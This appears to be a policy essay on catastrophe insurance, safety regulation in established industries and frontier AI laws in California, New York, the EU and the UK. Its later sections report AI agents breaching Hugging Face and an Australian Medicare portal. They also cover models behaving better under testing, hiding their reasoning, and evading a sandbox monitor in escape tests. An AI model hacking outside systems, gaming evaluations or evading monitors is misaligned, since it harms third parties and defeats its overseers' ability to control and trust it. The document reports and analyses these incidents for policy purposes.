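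Trout agrees that the rapid pace of change is a serious problem but thinks insurers can cope with missing data. They can test an AI system cheaply, which they can't do with a nuclear meltdown. They can also demand safeguards even if they don't know what premium to charge. A premium that rises with the scale of a developer's business gives the developer a reason to expand more slowly, but not to take more care at a given size.

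Tests will help less if models learn to behave better during them, as Anthropic's warnings to investors suggest they might. Insurers may learn more from near misses, such as the times OpenAI lost control of its agents in testing. An insurer could compare records of near misses across developers, but it would need a contract or a law that required every developer to share them honestly.

Insurers have done much better with dangers they anticipated. Life insurers had planned for pandemics and got through COVID-19 fairly well, while insurers covering businesses for lost trade had not foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily. Before September 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks that month cost them $32.5 billion, and many then stopped covering terrorism or raised their prices steeply. At Chicago's O'Hare airport, the price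 of each dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold. Trout therefore wants insurers to work through possible AI disasters before one happens.

### Compulsory insurance for the largest developers

If insurance is voluntary, the companies that most underestimate the danger are the least likely to buy it. Trout would require a few companies to insure against a short list of disasters, and compares this proposal with a broader requirement.

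| | Broad requirement | Trout's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy cover | Many developers and businesses that use AI | A few frontier developers |
| Harms | A wide range, many of them small | Named catastrophic risks |
| Amount of cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers may exclude disasters | None for infrastructure failure or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm |
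| Who may provide it | Any insurer, including a captive | Only insurers with a high financial rating, and no captives |

Trout expects the broad version to achieve very little. Insurers would exclude the worst disasters, compete on price and wait for claims before judging how large the risk was, while the biggest developers would use their captive insurers, which they own.

Since ordinary insurers probably wouldn't offer $2 billion of cover, Trout wants developers to form a mutual insurer. It would set safety conditions, borrow engineers from its members and pay for research that all of them could use. If developers refused, the government could make commercial insurers form a pool like the nuclear one, though this pool would probably charge more than the mutual. With annual premiums at 6% to 10% of the limit, $2 billion of cover would cost each developer $120 million to $200 million a year.

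The premium alone would not stop a race between developers that can already afford the damages. If the premium equals the damages a firm expects to pay, the firm is no worse off than before, so the payoffs in the two-firm race stay the same. Trout acknowledges this and relies more on the insurer's power to impose conditions. If no developer could operate without cover, the mutual could remove the reward for speed by refusing to insure reckless developers.

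It is doubtful whether a mutual would use this power. Its members would be rivals and might vote for rules that slowed none of them down. They might also be unwilling to let one another's engineers examine their most valuable systems. The nuclear mutual mainly covers damage to its members' own plants, which they already want to avoid, while an AI mutual would cover harm to strangers. A compulsory pool run by commercial insurers would be more independent but know less about the technology.

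The $2 billion of cover is also small compared with the damage the worst disasters could do. It would pay for less than 2% of the damage from another Hurricane Katrina. The insurer would lose that full amount whether a disaster did $10 billion of harm or $1 trillion, so it would have no extra financial reason to prevent the larger one. This matters less if the same precautions prevent both, as Trout expects.

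An insurer also has no reason to prevent harm for which its customer isn't liable. The Institute for Law & AI raises this objection to the suggestion that insurance could work without liability in its comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models* (2025). If a court decided that OpenAI owed nothing for a break-in, for example, its liability insurer would owe nothing either, apart from any legal costs the policy covered. Trout therefore proposes making developers strictly liable for the named disasters, up to a fixed limit, and protecting other companies from lawsuits over them.

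## Government safety regulation in established industries

Liability and insurance make a firm pay for harm or the risk of causing it. A regulator can stop the firm from selling its product. A 2002 article in the Cato Institute's magazine Regulation accepts that governments can justify safety rules where market pressure is weak because people misjudge a risk or firms ignore harm to outsiders. Whether the rules work depends on what evidence a firm must produce, who judges it and what happens if the firm falls short. All three vary by industry in the United States.

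| Industry | What the firm must show | Who judges it | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | Trials showing that the drug is safe and works | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), before sale | The firm can't sell the drug |
| Aircraft | Analyses, ground tests and test flights | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with help from the maker's own staff, before sale | No certificate, or grounding if the aircraft is already flying |
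| Cars | Its own certificate that the car meets federal standards | The maker, with later checks by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | A recall and sometimes a fine |
| Workplaces | Safe conditions when an inspector calls, and injury records | The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) or a state equivalent | An order to fix the hazard, and usually a fine |

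### Medicines: approval before sale

Until 1938 an American company could sell a new medicine without checking whether it was poisonous. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a toxic solvent, and sold it as Elixir Sulfanilamide. It killed more than 100 people, many of them children. The FDA could seize the remaining bottles only because the word "elixir" implied that they contained alcohol, which they didn't. In 1938 Congress required companies to send the FDA evidence of safety before selling a new drug. If the FDA didn't object within 60 days, the company could usually start selling the drug.

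In 1960 a company applied to the FDA to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, found the evidence inadequate and kept asking for more. By the end of 1961, doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects. It harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide, but only 17 known cases were in the United States, where the company had given samples to doctors. In 1962 Congress abolished automatic approval, so companies had to wait for the FDA to approve a drug. They also had to prove that it was effective as well as safe.

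A company today begins with laboratory and animal tests. It sends the results to the FDA, which has 30 days to block trials in people. The human trials usually have three phases:

- Phase 1 tests the drug on 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers, to find a safe dose.
- Phase 2 tests it on up to several hundred patients, to see whether it seems to work and to look for side effects.
- Phase 3 tests it on several hundred to several thousand patients, usually against a placebo or an existing treatment.

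The company then submits its data. The FDA's own doctors and statisticians reanalyse the data, and its inspectors may visit the factory and the hospitals that ran the trials. The FDA can refuse approval, ask for another trial or approve the drug for fewer patients than the company wanted. Only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market, mostly because the others fail in the companies' own trials.

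Even a large trial can miss a rare side effect. If a drug harms one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has only a 26% chance of including anyone it harms. The FDA therefore collects reports of side effects after approval and can demand new studies, stronger warnings or withdrawal. Reports are better for detecting unusual injuries than injuries that are common anyway. Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx for five years before a long trial showed in 2004 that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Doctors had struggled to notice the extra cases because so many people have heart attacks without taking the drug.

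Thalidomide is good evidence for requiring approval before sale, since it did much less damage in the United States, where Frances Kelsey of the FDA held it back. But it is only one case, and Kelsey was acting under the 1938 drug law, so it doesn't show what the stricter 1962 law added.

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 law had done more harm than good. Far fewer new drugs had reached American patients each year since it passed, and Peltzman found little sign that the new drugs worked better. The law may not explain the whole decline, which began before 1962. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic profile of Peltzman, reports that the FDA had begun to concede that a "drug lag" existed.

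Suppose 19 out of 20 new drugs each save 200 lives a year, while the twentieth has a hidden danger that would kill 2,000 people before anyone noticed. An extra year of trials that always catches the danger would save those 2,000 people, but 3,800 others would die waiting for the good drugs. If the good drugs each saved only 50 lives a year, the delay would lead to 950 deaths, and the extra trials would save more lives than they lost. Regulators seldom know these numbers, and they have a personal reason to err on the side of delay, because everyone can see the victims of a bad drug, while people who die waiting for a good one rarely know that it would have saved them.

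Some of the delay in FDA drug approvals came from a shortage of reviewers, not from caution. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that let the agency hire more of them, and approval times roughly halved over the following decade.

### Aircraft: certification and independent investigation

An aircraft manufacturer has to show the FAA that any failure that could destroy the aircraft is extremely unlikely, which in practice means a chance of about one in a billion per hour of flight. Nobody can run a test for a billion hours, so engineers calculate the figure from the failure rates of individual parts. If a sensor fails once in 100,000 hours, an aircraft that depends on it alone falls far short of the target. With two sensors that fail independently, the chance of losing both in the same hour is one in 10 billion. The manufacturer backs up these calculations with ground tests and test flights.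 It also needs separate FAA approval for the design, the factory and each finished aircraft.

A different agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates aircraft crashes. It can't make rules or punish anyone. Because it is independent, it can blame the FAA as well as the airline or manufacturer. People suing for damages can't use its official report as evidence. Pilots can also report near misses in confidence to a system run by NASA, and the FAA normally doesn't penalise them for honest mistakes they report.

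Between February 2009 and January 2025, no American passenger airliner had a crash that killed more than one person. Regulation was only part of the reason, because engines, navigation and pilot training also improved. But many of those improvements followed from investigations.

### How the Boeing 737 MAX passed

In 2011 Boeing was under pressure from a more efficient Airbus model and decided to update its old 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The engines on the updated version, the 737 MAX, were larger and sat further forward, which made the nose tend to rise in some unusual manoeuvres. Boeing added software, called MCAS, that automatically pushed the nose down. Boeing also wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed that training.

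The law lets the FAA delegate certification work to a manufacturer's own employees, because the agency has too few specialists to check everything itself. Boeing's staff assessed the safety of MCAS, the 737 MAX's automated flight-control software. The original version could move the tail only slightly, and only when two different kinds of measurement triggered it. In 2016 Boeing made it about four times as powerful, extended it to lower speeds and let a single sensor trigger it.

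The FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to know did not know how much the Boeing 737 MAX's flight-control software had changed when they agreed to leave it out of the pilots' manual. Boeing assumed that a crew would correct a malfunction within about four seconds, but one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator.

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. In October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia caused the plane's flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly, and all 189 people on board died. The FAA told airlines how pilots should respond but let the aircraft keep flying. The agency estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. In March 2019, the same software caused an Ethiopian Airlines flight to crash, killing 157 people. Chinese and European regulators grounded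 the MAX before the FAA did.

The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months, and the crisis cost Boeing roughly $20 billion. In 2021 the company admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, the plane's automated flight-control software. The risk of such a large loss did not keep Boeing careful, presumably because the people making the decisions didn't expect it to happen.

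The FAA had delegated certification work to manufacturers for decades while flying became safer, so delegation doesn't always fail. On the 737 MAX, however, Boeing's employees were checking their own company's design while it raced a rival, and the FAA didn't understand the software well enough to notice what they had left out. In 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and gave the FAA more control over the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf.

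Economists have a more cynical explanation for failures like this, which they call capture, where an industry comes to control its own regulator. Suppose a lax rule saves five firms $10 million each and costs 100 million people $1 each. Every firm has good reason to hire lobbyists, while hardly anyone will fight over a dollar. According to Peltzman's retrospective on this research, economists came to believe that compact groups, usually of producers, dominated regulators' decisions, and this view led the field for about a decade. Much of the early evidence concerned prices rather than safety. The MAX case looks partly like capture, but a regulator that simply lacks experts will also end up relying on the industry.

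### Cars: standards and recalls

In the United States, the manufacturer certifies that a new car meets federal safety standards, as NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* explains. The government does not approve the car before it goes on sale. The standards are specific enough to make this workable. In one frontal test, for example, a car hits a barrier at up to 35 miles an hour, and the forces on a dummy's head must stay below a set limit. NHTSA later buys some cars and tests them itself.

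A car can meet every standard and still have a dangerous fault. A manufacturer that finds one must tell NHTSA and repair the cars for free. This system depends heavily on manufacturers being honest. Some General Motors engineers knew for years about an ignition switch that could turn off the engine, and the airbags with it, while the car was moving. NHTSA twice considered investigating and decided not to. General Motors recalled 2.6 million cars in 2014, and its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths. NHTSA imposed the largest fine the law then allowed, $35 million, on a company with yearly revenue of about $155 billion. General Motors later paid $900 million to settle a criminal case.

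NHTSA estimates that the technologies covered by its standards have saved many lives. Kahane describes the method in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*. The agency compares deaths in cars built just before and just after a model gained a safety device, to estimate how much the device reduces the risk of dying in a crash. It then uses that reduction and the number of deaths that occurred to estimate how many more people would have died without the device.

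For example, suppose 381 belted drivers died in head-on crashes in cars with airbags. If airbags cut deaths by 25.3%, 381 ÷ 0.747, or 510, would have died without them. Seat belts cut deaths by 42%, so without belts either, 510 ÷ 0.58, or 879, would have died. Energy-absorbing steering columns cut deaths by 12.1%, so without those too, 1,000 would have died. Together the three devices saved 619 people.

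Across all devices and crashes, this method gives an estimate of 613,501 lives saved between 1960 and 2012. Seat belts accounted for more than half, but they saved few lives until more people wore them. The annual estimate rose from about 4,800 lives in 1984 to about 11,300 in 1988, as states passed laws requiring drivers to wear seat belts. Only 2,935 of the 613,501 people saved were pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists. The standards have mostly protected people inside the cars, who already had reason to care about safety when they bought one.

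NHTSA's press release on a newer estimate, covering 1968 to 2019, credits its standards with preventing more than 860,000 deaths. *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024), the report behind the press release, attributes 552,174 of those lives saved, or 64%, to the standards and the rest to devices that manufacturers fitted voluntarily. Pressure from customers may also explain some of the voluntary fitting. IIHS, a research institute funded by American car insurers, says that cars became safer in response to both federal standards and published crash ratings.

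NHTSA estimates the cost of the standards by having engineers take cars apart and work out how much each safety feature adds. Simons and colleagues put the total cost of the technologies, including extra fuel, at just over $1 trillion, and the benefits at $17.3 trillion. The benefits are $3.7 trillion if they count only economic losses, such as medical bills and missed work, and leave out the value people place on staying alive and healthy.

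### Do drivers cancel out the gain?

These estimates assume that people would have driven the same way without the devices. Kahane acknowledges this and adds that if deaths had kept rising, the public might have demanded tougher licensing or lower speed limits.

The assumption matters because drivers who feel safer may take more risks. Suppose seat belts halve the chance of dying in a crash, but belted drivers have 20% more crashes. A group that would have had 1,000 deaths without belts will have 600 with them, so belts save 400 lives. Using its method, NHTSA would double the 600 deaths to estimate that 1,200 people would have died without belts, and would report that belts had saved 600 lives.

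Peltzman claimed in 1975 that less careful driving had cancelled the entire benefit of the early car safety standards. The required devices included seat belts, padded instrument panels and energy-absorbing steering columns, according to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. Engineering studies implied that deaths would have been 20% higher without them. But Peltzman projected deaths from trends before the standards and found that actual deaths were no lower overall. He thought that the devices had saved some people in cars, but that more pedestrians had died because people drove less carefully.

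Most later researchers accept that some drivers respond this way but doubt that the response is so large. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offsetting but concluded that the engineering gains appeared to "swamp" it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, reran Peltzman's basic model with richer data and found little or none. But Chirinko and Harper (1993), in *Buckle up or slow down?*, estimated a sizeable effect, though imprecisely.

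Whether riskier driving cancels the benefit of a safety device probably depends on the device. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) found that it appeared to do so for early airbags and antilock brakes. *Safety Standards Make an Impact* (The Regulatory Review, 2015) reports that NHTSA's own evaluations didn't find that antilock brakes reduced deaths either. Drivers can feel antilock brakes working and may come to rely on them, but they don't notice a safer steering column until they crash. Behaviour would also have to change much more to cancel the benefit of a very effective device. If seat belts halve the risk of dying in a crash, belted drivers would need to have twice as many crashes to cancel that benefit.

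State seat belt laws offer a better test, because states passed them at different times. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) found that belts reduced total deaths, though by much less than NHTSA assumed, and found no significant evidence that drivers took more risks. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2023) added 22 years of data and found that laws letting police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt were associated with 5% to 9% fewer deaths among people in vehicles.

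Maheshri and Winston (2026) argue in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research* that NHTSA's whole approach is unsound. They point out that studies of crashes estimate that seat belts cut deaths by 40% to 60%, while studies of whole states find about 10%. They attribute the difference to crash data that leave out everyone who didn't crash, which hides any change in how people drive. Cautious people are also more likely to wear belts.

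Part of this gap, though, exists simply because a law changes the behaviour of only some drivers. If it raises belt use from 50% to 65%, belts cut the risk of death by 45%, and drivers take no extra risks, deaths will fall by about 9%. That is at the top of the range Anderson and colleagues found.

Maheshri and Winston also note that belt use rose from about 70% to 92% between 2000 and 2023, while road deaths fell by only 2%. But Americans drove about 18% more miles in 2023 than in 2000, so deaths per mile fell considerably.

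Peltzman, in Chicago Booth's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, later called the 1975 study "a primitive piece of work" and said the debate was now about how large the response is in particular cases. NHTSA's totals are probably too high, but they would have to be far too high for the standards to have cost more than they were worth. Even if drivers' response had cancelled three quarters of the $17.3 trillion benefit, the rest would be worth about four times the cost. On the narrower economic measure, the remaining quarter would be worth slightly less than the cost.

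### Workplaces: inspections and fines

OSHA and its state equivalents set rules on workplace dangers such as unguarded machines, and their inspectors usually arrive without warning. The agencies can give an employer a deadline to fix a hazard, and in 2025 they could fine an employer up to about $16,500 for a serious violation. Employers can appeal, and federal inspectors generally need a court order to stop dangerous work immediately.

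Inspectors make about 100,000 visits a year to roughly 8 million workplaces, so the average workplace has a little over a 1% chance of being inspected in a given year. At that rate, the expected fine for a serious violation is only about $200 a year. If inspections work, the threat of fines can't be the only reason.

The effect of safety inspections is hard to measure, because inspectors often go where someone has just had an accident. Injuries tend to fall after an unusually bad year anyway, so a drop after an inspection may not be due to the inspection. Inspectors also make firms keep better records, which can make injuries seem to rise.

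Researchers could avoid both problems in California, which chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that inspectors could have chosen but didn't. It counted injuries from insurance claims, because inspections give firms no new reason to report claims.

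Inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries than the comparison group, and their injury costs were 26% lower. The plausible ranges are wide, at 2% to 18% for injuries and 8% to 51% for costs. Levine (2012) told Congress that there was evidence of fewer injuries for at least five years. Among the inspected firms, 4.4% did not survive the study period, compared with 5.6% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers also found no loss of jobs or sales, although the sales estimate was too imprecise to rule out a fall of 8%.

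The comparison wasn't quite a randomised experiment, because the researchers didn't have the list from which the state had drawn its sample and had to choose the comparison firms themselves. A review by the U.S. Department of Labor therefore rates the causal evidence as moderate, but notes that injuries in the two groups followed similar trends before the inspections, which makes a large bias less likely. Several older studies had found no effect, but the inspections they studied weren't randomly chosen.

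Levine estimates that each inspection saved employers and their insurers between $98,000 and $197,000 over five years. Most of this estimate comes from an insurer's survey in which executives guessed at indirect costs such as lost production, so the figure is rough. If it is even partly right, many firms had been neglecting precautions that would have paid for themselves. Inspectors may have helped by pointing out hazards that managers had overlooked. The study doesn't measure whether the threat of an inspection makes uninspected firms safer.

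### Household products

The Consumer Product Safety Commission has a less impressive record. Congress created it in 1972 to regulate thousands of products, from cribs to lawnmowers, and it can set standards, ban products and order recalls. In 1985, Viscusi looked for its effect on accident rates and found no marked improvement.

Viscusi had also found that child-resistant caps on aspirin bottles did not clearly reduce poisonings. He suggested that parents had become less careful about where they kept the bottles or had left awkward caps off. But Gregory Rodgers, an economist at the commission, later estimated in a 1996 study that caps on prescription medicines had cut poisoning deaths among young children by about 45%. Perhaps some of the commission's rules were useful but had benefits too small to show up in broad accident figures, the same problem that affected Priest's study of liability.

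### What regulation seems to need

Regulation is easier to enforce when the regulator can measure the danger. Crash dummies give manufacturers and NHTSA the same kind of measurements, and an inspector can see whether a machine has a guard. But firms may learn to pass the test without removing the danger. Volkswagen programmed about 11 million diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and pollute less during them. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers exposed the problem by measuring the exhaust while driving the cars.

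Regulators also need to learn from products in use. NHTSA's 2004 estimate of lives saved left out electronic stability control, which helps drivers avoid skids, because too few cars had it. By 2012 the agency had enough data to estimate that the system had saved 1,362 lives that year. Drug regulators and crash investigators learn in a similar way. People are injured or killed while the evidence builds up, so this approach is tolerable only if each accident is small compared with the product's benefits.

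Safety regulation doesn't help if the regulator can't understand the evidence or act on it. The FDA employs people who can reanalyse a company's trials, and it can keep a drug off the market until they are satisfied, so the company gains nothing by rushing. The Consumer Product Safety Commission doesn't approve most products before sale, and its small staff has to cover all of them.

Regulators can also use their power to hold up sales after they approve a product. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts that hold it in place. The FAA refused to let Boeing increase production until the company improved its quality control. Unlike a one-time fine, this order cost Boeing more the longer it took to fix its factories.

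## Government regulation of frontier AI

Developers can sell a frontier AI model in the United States and Europe without first getting a regulator's approval. California and New York have passed laws that make the largest developers publish safety plans and report certain incidents. The European Union's AI Act requires more, and since August 2026 EU officials have been able to order a dangerous model off the market.

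Governments regulate other dangerous products more strictly than AI. Özcan, in *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, compared AI with nuclear energy, food, medicines and aviation. In those four industries, a government agency commonly decides how much risk is acceptable, companies have to show that their products are safe enough, and inspectors check them repeatedly. Regulators also learn from accidents and can halt sales. AI developers still make most of these decisions themselves.

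| | What a large developer must do | Who checks | Largest fine | Power in the law to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety plan and follow it, summarise the risks of each new model, report the gravest incidents | The Office of Emergency Services collects reports and the Attorney General can sue | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Register, publish a safety plan, report incidents within 72 hours | A new office at the state's financial regulator, and the Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No |
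| EU AI Act | Test each model, reduce its serious risks, keep it secure, report serious incidents | The European Commission | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Nothing specific to frontier models | The AI Security Institute, if the developer agrees | None | No |

### California's safety plans

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). A developer of such a model must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk if its yearly revenue exceeds $500 million. The law defines a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack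 or serious crime without real human supervision, or escaping control.

The plan has to explain how the developer tests for dangerous abilities, what safeguards it adds and how it uses outside evaluators. But the developer chooses what to promise, since the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The state can fine a developer that breaks its own plan, which makes its voluntary promises legally binding.

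Fining developers for breaking their own safety plans gives them a reason to promise little. Suppose one company promises to stop training any model that scores above 50% on a test of hacking skill, while a rival promises only to take appropriate action. If both keep training a model that scores 60%, the state can fine the first company but would struggle to show that the second broke any promise. A company can also weaken its plan, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

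The fines are small for companies of this size. A developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue earns $1 million about every 11 minutes. In the two-firm race, fines this small would barely change L, the cost of failure to the firm. The publicity could matter more. The law also forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a developer that the state caught lying might lose the trust of customers and courts.

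*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which influenced SB 53, called for a "trust but verify" approach. Singer, Bateman and colleagues examined how that approach was working in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. They consider SB 53 a critical first step, because companies have most of the technical expertise and the government needs evidence before it can write better rules. But they think California must strengthen its ability to evaluate models and ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

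California currently has few ways to verify anything. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) points out that the law, SB 53, created no dedicated regulator and doesn't require developers to be able to shut a model down. The Office of Emergency Services receives confidential summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally, but the law gives it no right to test those models. The state's best source of information may be the developers' employees. SB 53 protects those who work on catastrophic risks if they warn the Attorney General about a serious danger or a violation.

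Governments also compete with developers for the small number of people who understand the technology. Of the people who wrote or advised on the Carnegie study, one has since joined Anthropic, one OpenAI and one the California office that collects incident reports. Officials who hope to work for a developer later may be reluctant to upset it.

### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53 but has tighter deadlines and more people to enforce it. Developers above the same $500 million revenue threshold must register by 1 January 2027 and report incidents within 72 hours, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). California allows 15 days for most incidents. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* reports that a new office at the Department of Financial Services will oversee the incident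 reports, while a dedicated team under the Attorney General enforces the law.

New York's AI oversight office has little time to prepare. It made its first full-time hire only in September, as Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. The governor said the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch", but it doesn't yet.

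The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. All developers that sell such models in the EU must document how the models work, and developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. Developers of models on sale before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

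The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself and order its developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A company with $50 billion in yearly revenue could be fined $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. A fine that large is enough to affect a company's decisions, and a recall could cost far more. But the Commission has had these powers for only four months, so it's too early to know how it will use them.

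Even the EU doesn't say how much risk is acceptable. Under a voluntary code of practice that accompanies the AI Act, each developer proposes its own criteria. Aircraft makers, by contrast, must meet a numerical limit. Without such a limit, officials and a developer may agree that a model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster and still disagree about whether the developer can sell it.

### British testers without legal powers

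The UK's AI Security Institute has more experience of testing frontier models than most governments, but developers give it access voluntarily. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, warns that this doesn't guarantee access to models before release. The institute also can't force a company to act when the two disagree about whether a model is safe.

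The committee identified ten gaps in British policy. The government has not defined which harms and risks are unacceptable. It has no legal right to test models, no independent check on companies' safety claims and no power to stop a release. Developers don't have to provide evidence of safety before release or report incidents afterwards. The committee also wants better protection for whistleblowers, better ways for victims to get compensation, and stronger controls on developers' internal use of models and on models anyone can download.

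SB 53 would fill only a few of these gaps, mainly on whistleblowers and the most serious incidents. The EU's law fills more, because the Commission can demand access and halt sales. The committee thinks the British government should decide which risks are acceptable and answer to Parliament, as ministers do for other public dangers. It also recommends a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, which would adapt to new technology better than a list of tests. But developers might not know what the duty required until a court or regulator told them.

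### The incidents that nobody had to report

The break-in at Hugging Face was the first big test of SB 53's reporting rules, and the state said they did not apply, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law requires reports of only four kinds of incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, without permission, and this causes death or injury.
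- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Tests designed to bring out this behaviour don't count.

The Hugging Face attack caused no known deaths or injuries, and nothing suggests that the damage came near $1 billion. The rule on deception comes closest to covering the attack, but it would require evidence that the agents had deceived OpenAI and that the risk of catastrophe had materially increased. California therefore learned of the attack because OpenAI chose to disclose it.

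An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have come closer to covering the attack. It would have required developers to report within 72 hours if a model did something nobody had asked for that clearly increased the risk of a critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Pho reports that Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, thinks Newsom should have kept it instead of the narrower SB 53.

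OpenAI opposed SB 53 but now wants California to strengthen it. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. OpenAI would define these as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This definition would cover the Hugging Face attack but not an agent that disabled OpenAI's own monitoring without touching anyone else's computers, although aviation regulators would want to know about a warning sign like that.

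By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). This was useful, but OpenAI decided what to publish and when. Such disclosures can also make an honest company look worse than a secretive one. A rival that reports no incidents may be safer, or it may have looked less hard or kept quiet. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) lists incidents at several of the largest developers, not only OpenAI.

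An Australian case shows the risk of late incident reporting. In June, one of OpenAI's agents breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the government heard about it only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". A more harmful breach could have exposed patients for three months before officials knew to protect them.

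A shorter deadline might not have helped. SB 53's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that doesn't monitor its agents could take months to discover one and still report on time. Under the law, developers also report to California officials and don't have to tell the victim or a foreign government. Australia would have needed a rule that covered smaller incidents and required OpenAI to look for them and warn whoever its agents had attacked.

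Governments could also do more with the reports they receive. If five developers each see the same strange behaviour once a year, each may dismiss it as a fluke, but an official who receives all five reports would see a pattern. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* suggests that the state could share confidential reports with other states through a system that financial regulators already use (Narayan, 2026). Britain has no equivalent reports to share. In September the chair of a parliamentary committee wrote to the AI minister to ask what reporting rules applied to incidents like the Hugging Face attack (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, House of Commons, 2026).

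AI developers lack the kind of protection given to pilots who report honest mistakes, and some may fear that a frank report will help someone sue them. But complete immunity would let a developer escape the consequences of recklessness by reporting it. A regulator could instead punish developers heavily for late or missing reports and be more lenient with those that report promptly.

### Why frontier models are hard to measure

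A company that tests a new drug knows roughly who will take it, at what dose and for which illness, so it can run trials on similar patients. A frontier model has no fixed use. The same model might write software, answer medical questions or run for days as an agent, and its users will think of tasks that no tester considered.

Suppose a developer gives a model 10,000 test requests and it does nothing dangerous. The true rate of dangerous behaviour could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, because a model with that rate would have about a 5% chance of passing every test. If people make 100 million similar requests a day, that rate would produce 30,000 dangerous responses. If their requests differ from the test requests, the true rate may be even higher.

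Researchers also disagree about which dangers matter most. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for the British Parliament, notes continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. Drug regulators, by contrast, can usually count how many patients had a side effect, even when they disagree about whether the drug's benefit justifies it.

The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models increasingly solve difficult problems without writing out their reasoning, which testers had relied on to see what a model was trying to do. Models have also become better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when asked to do so. In another test, researchers told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes (closed environments meant to contain them), and recent models got past a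 monitor that had access only to their actions more often than earlier ones did.

Researchers asked for the bad behaviour in these artificial tests, so the results don't show how often models would try it unprompted. But they suggest a regulator can't treat an absence of warning signs as strong evidence of safety. The institute thinks other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning.

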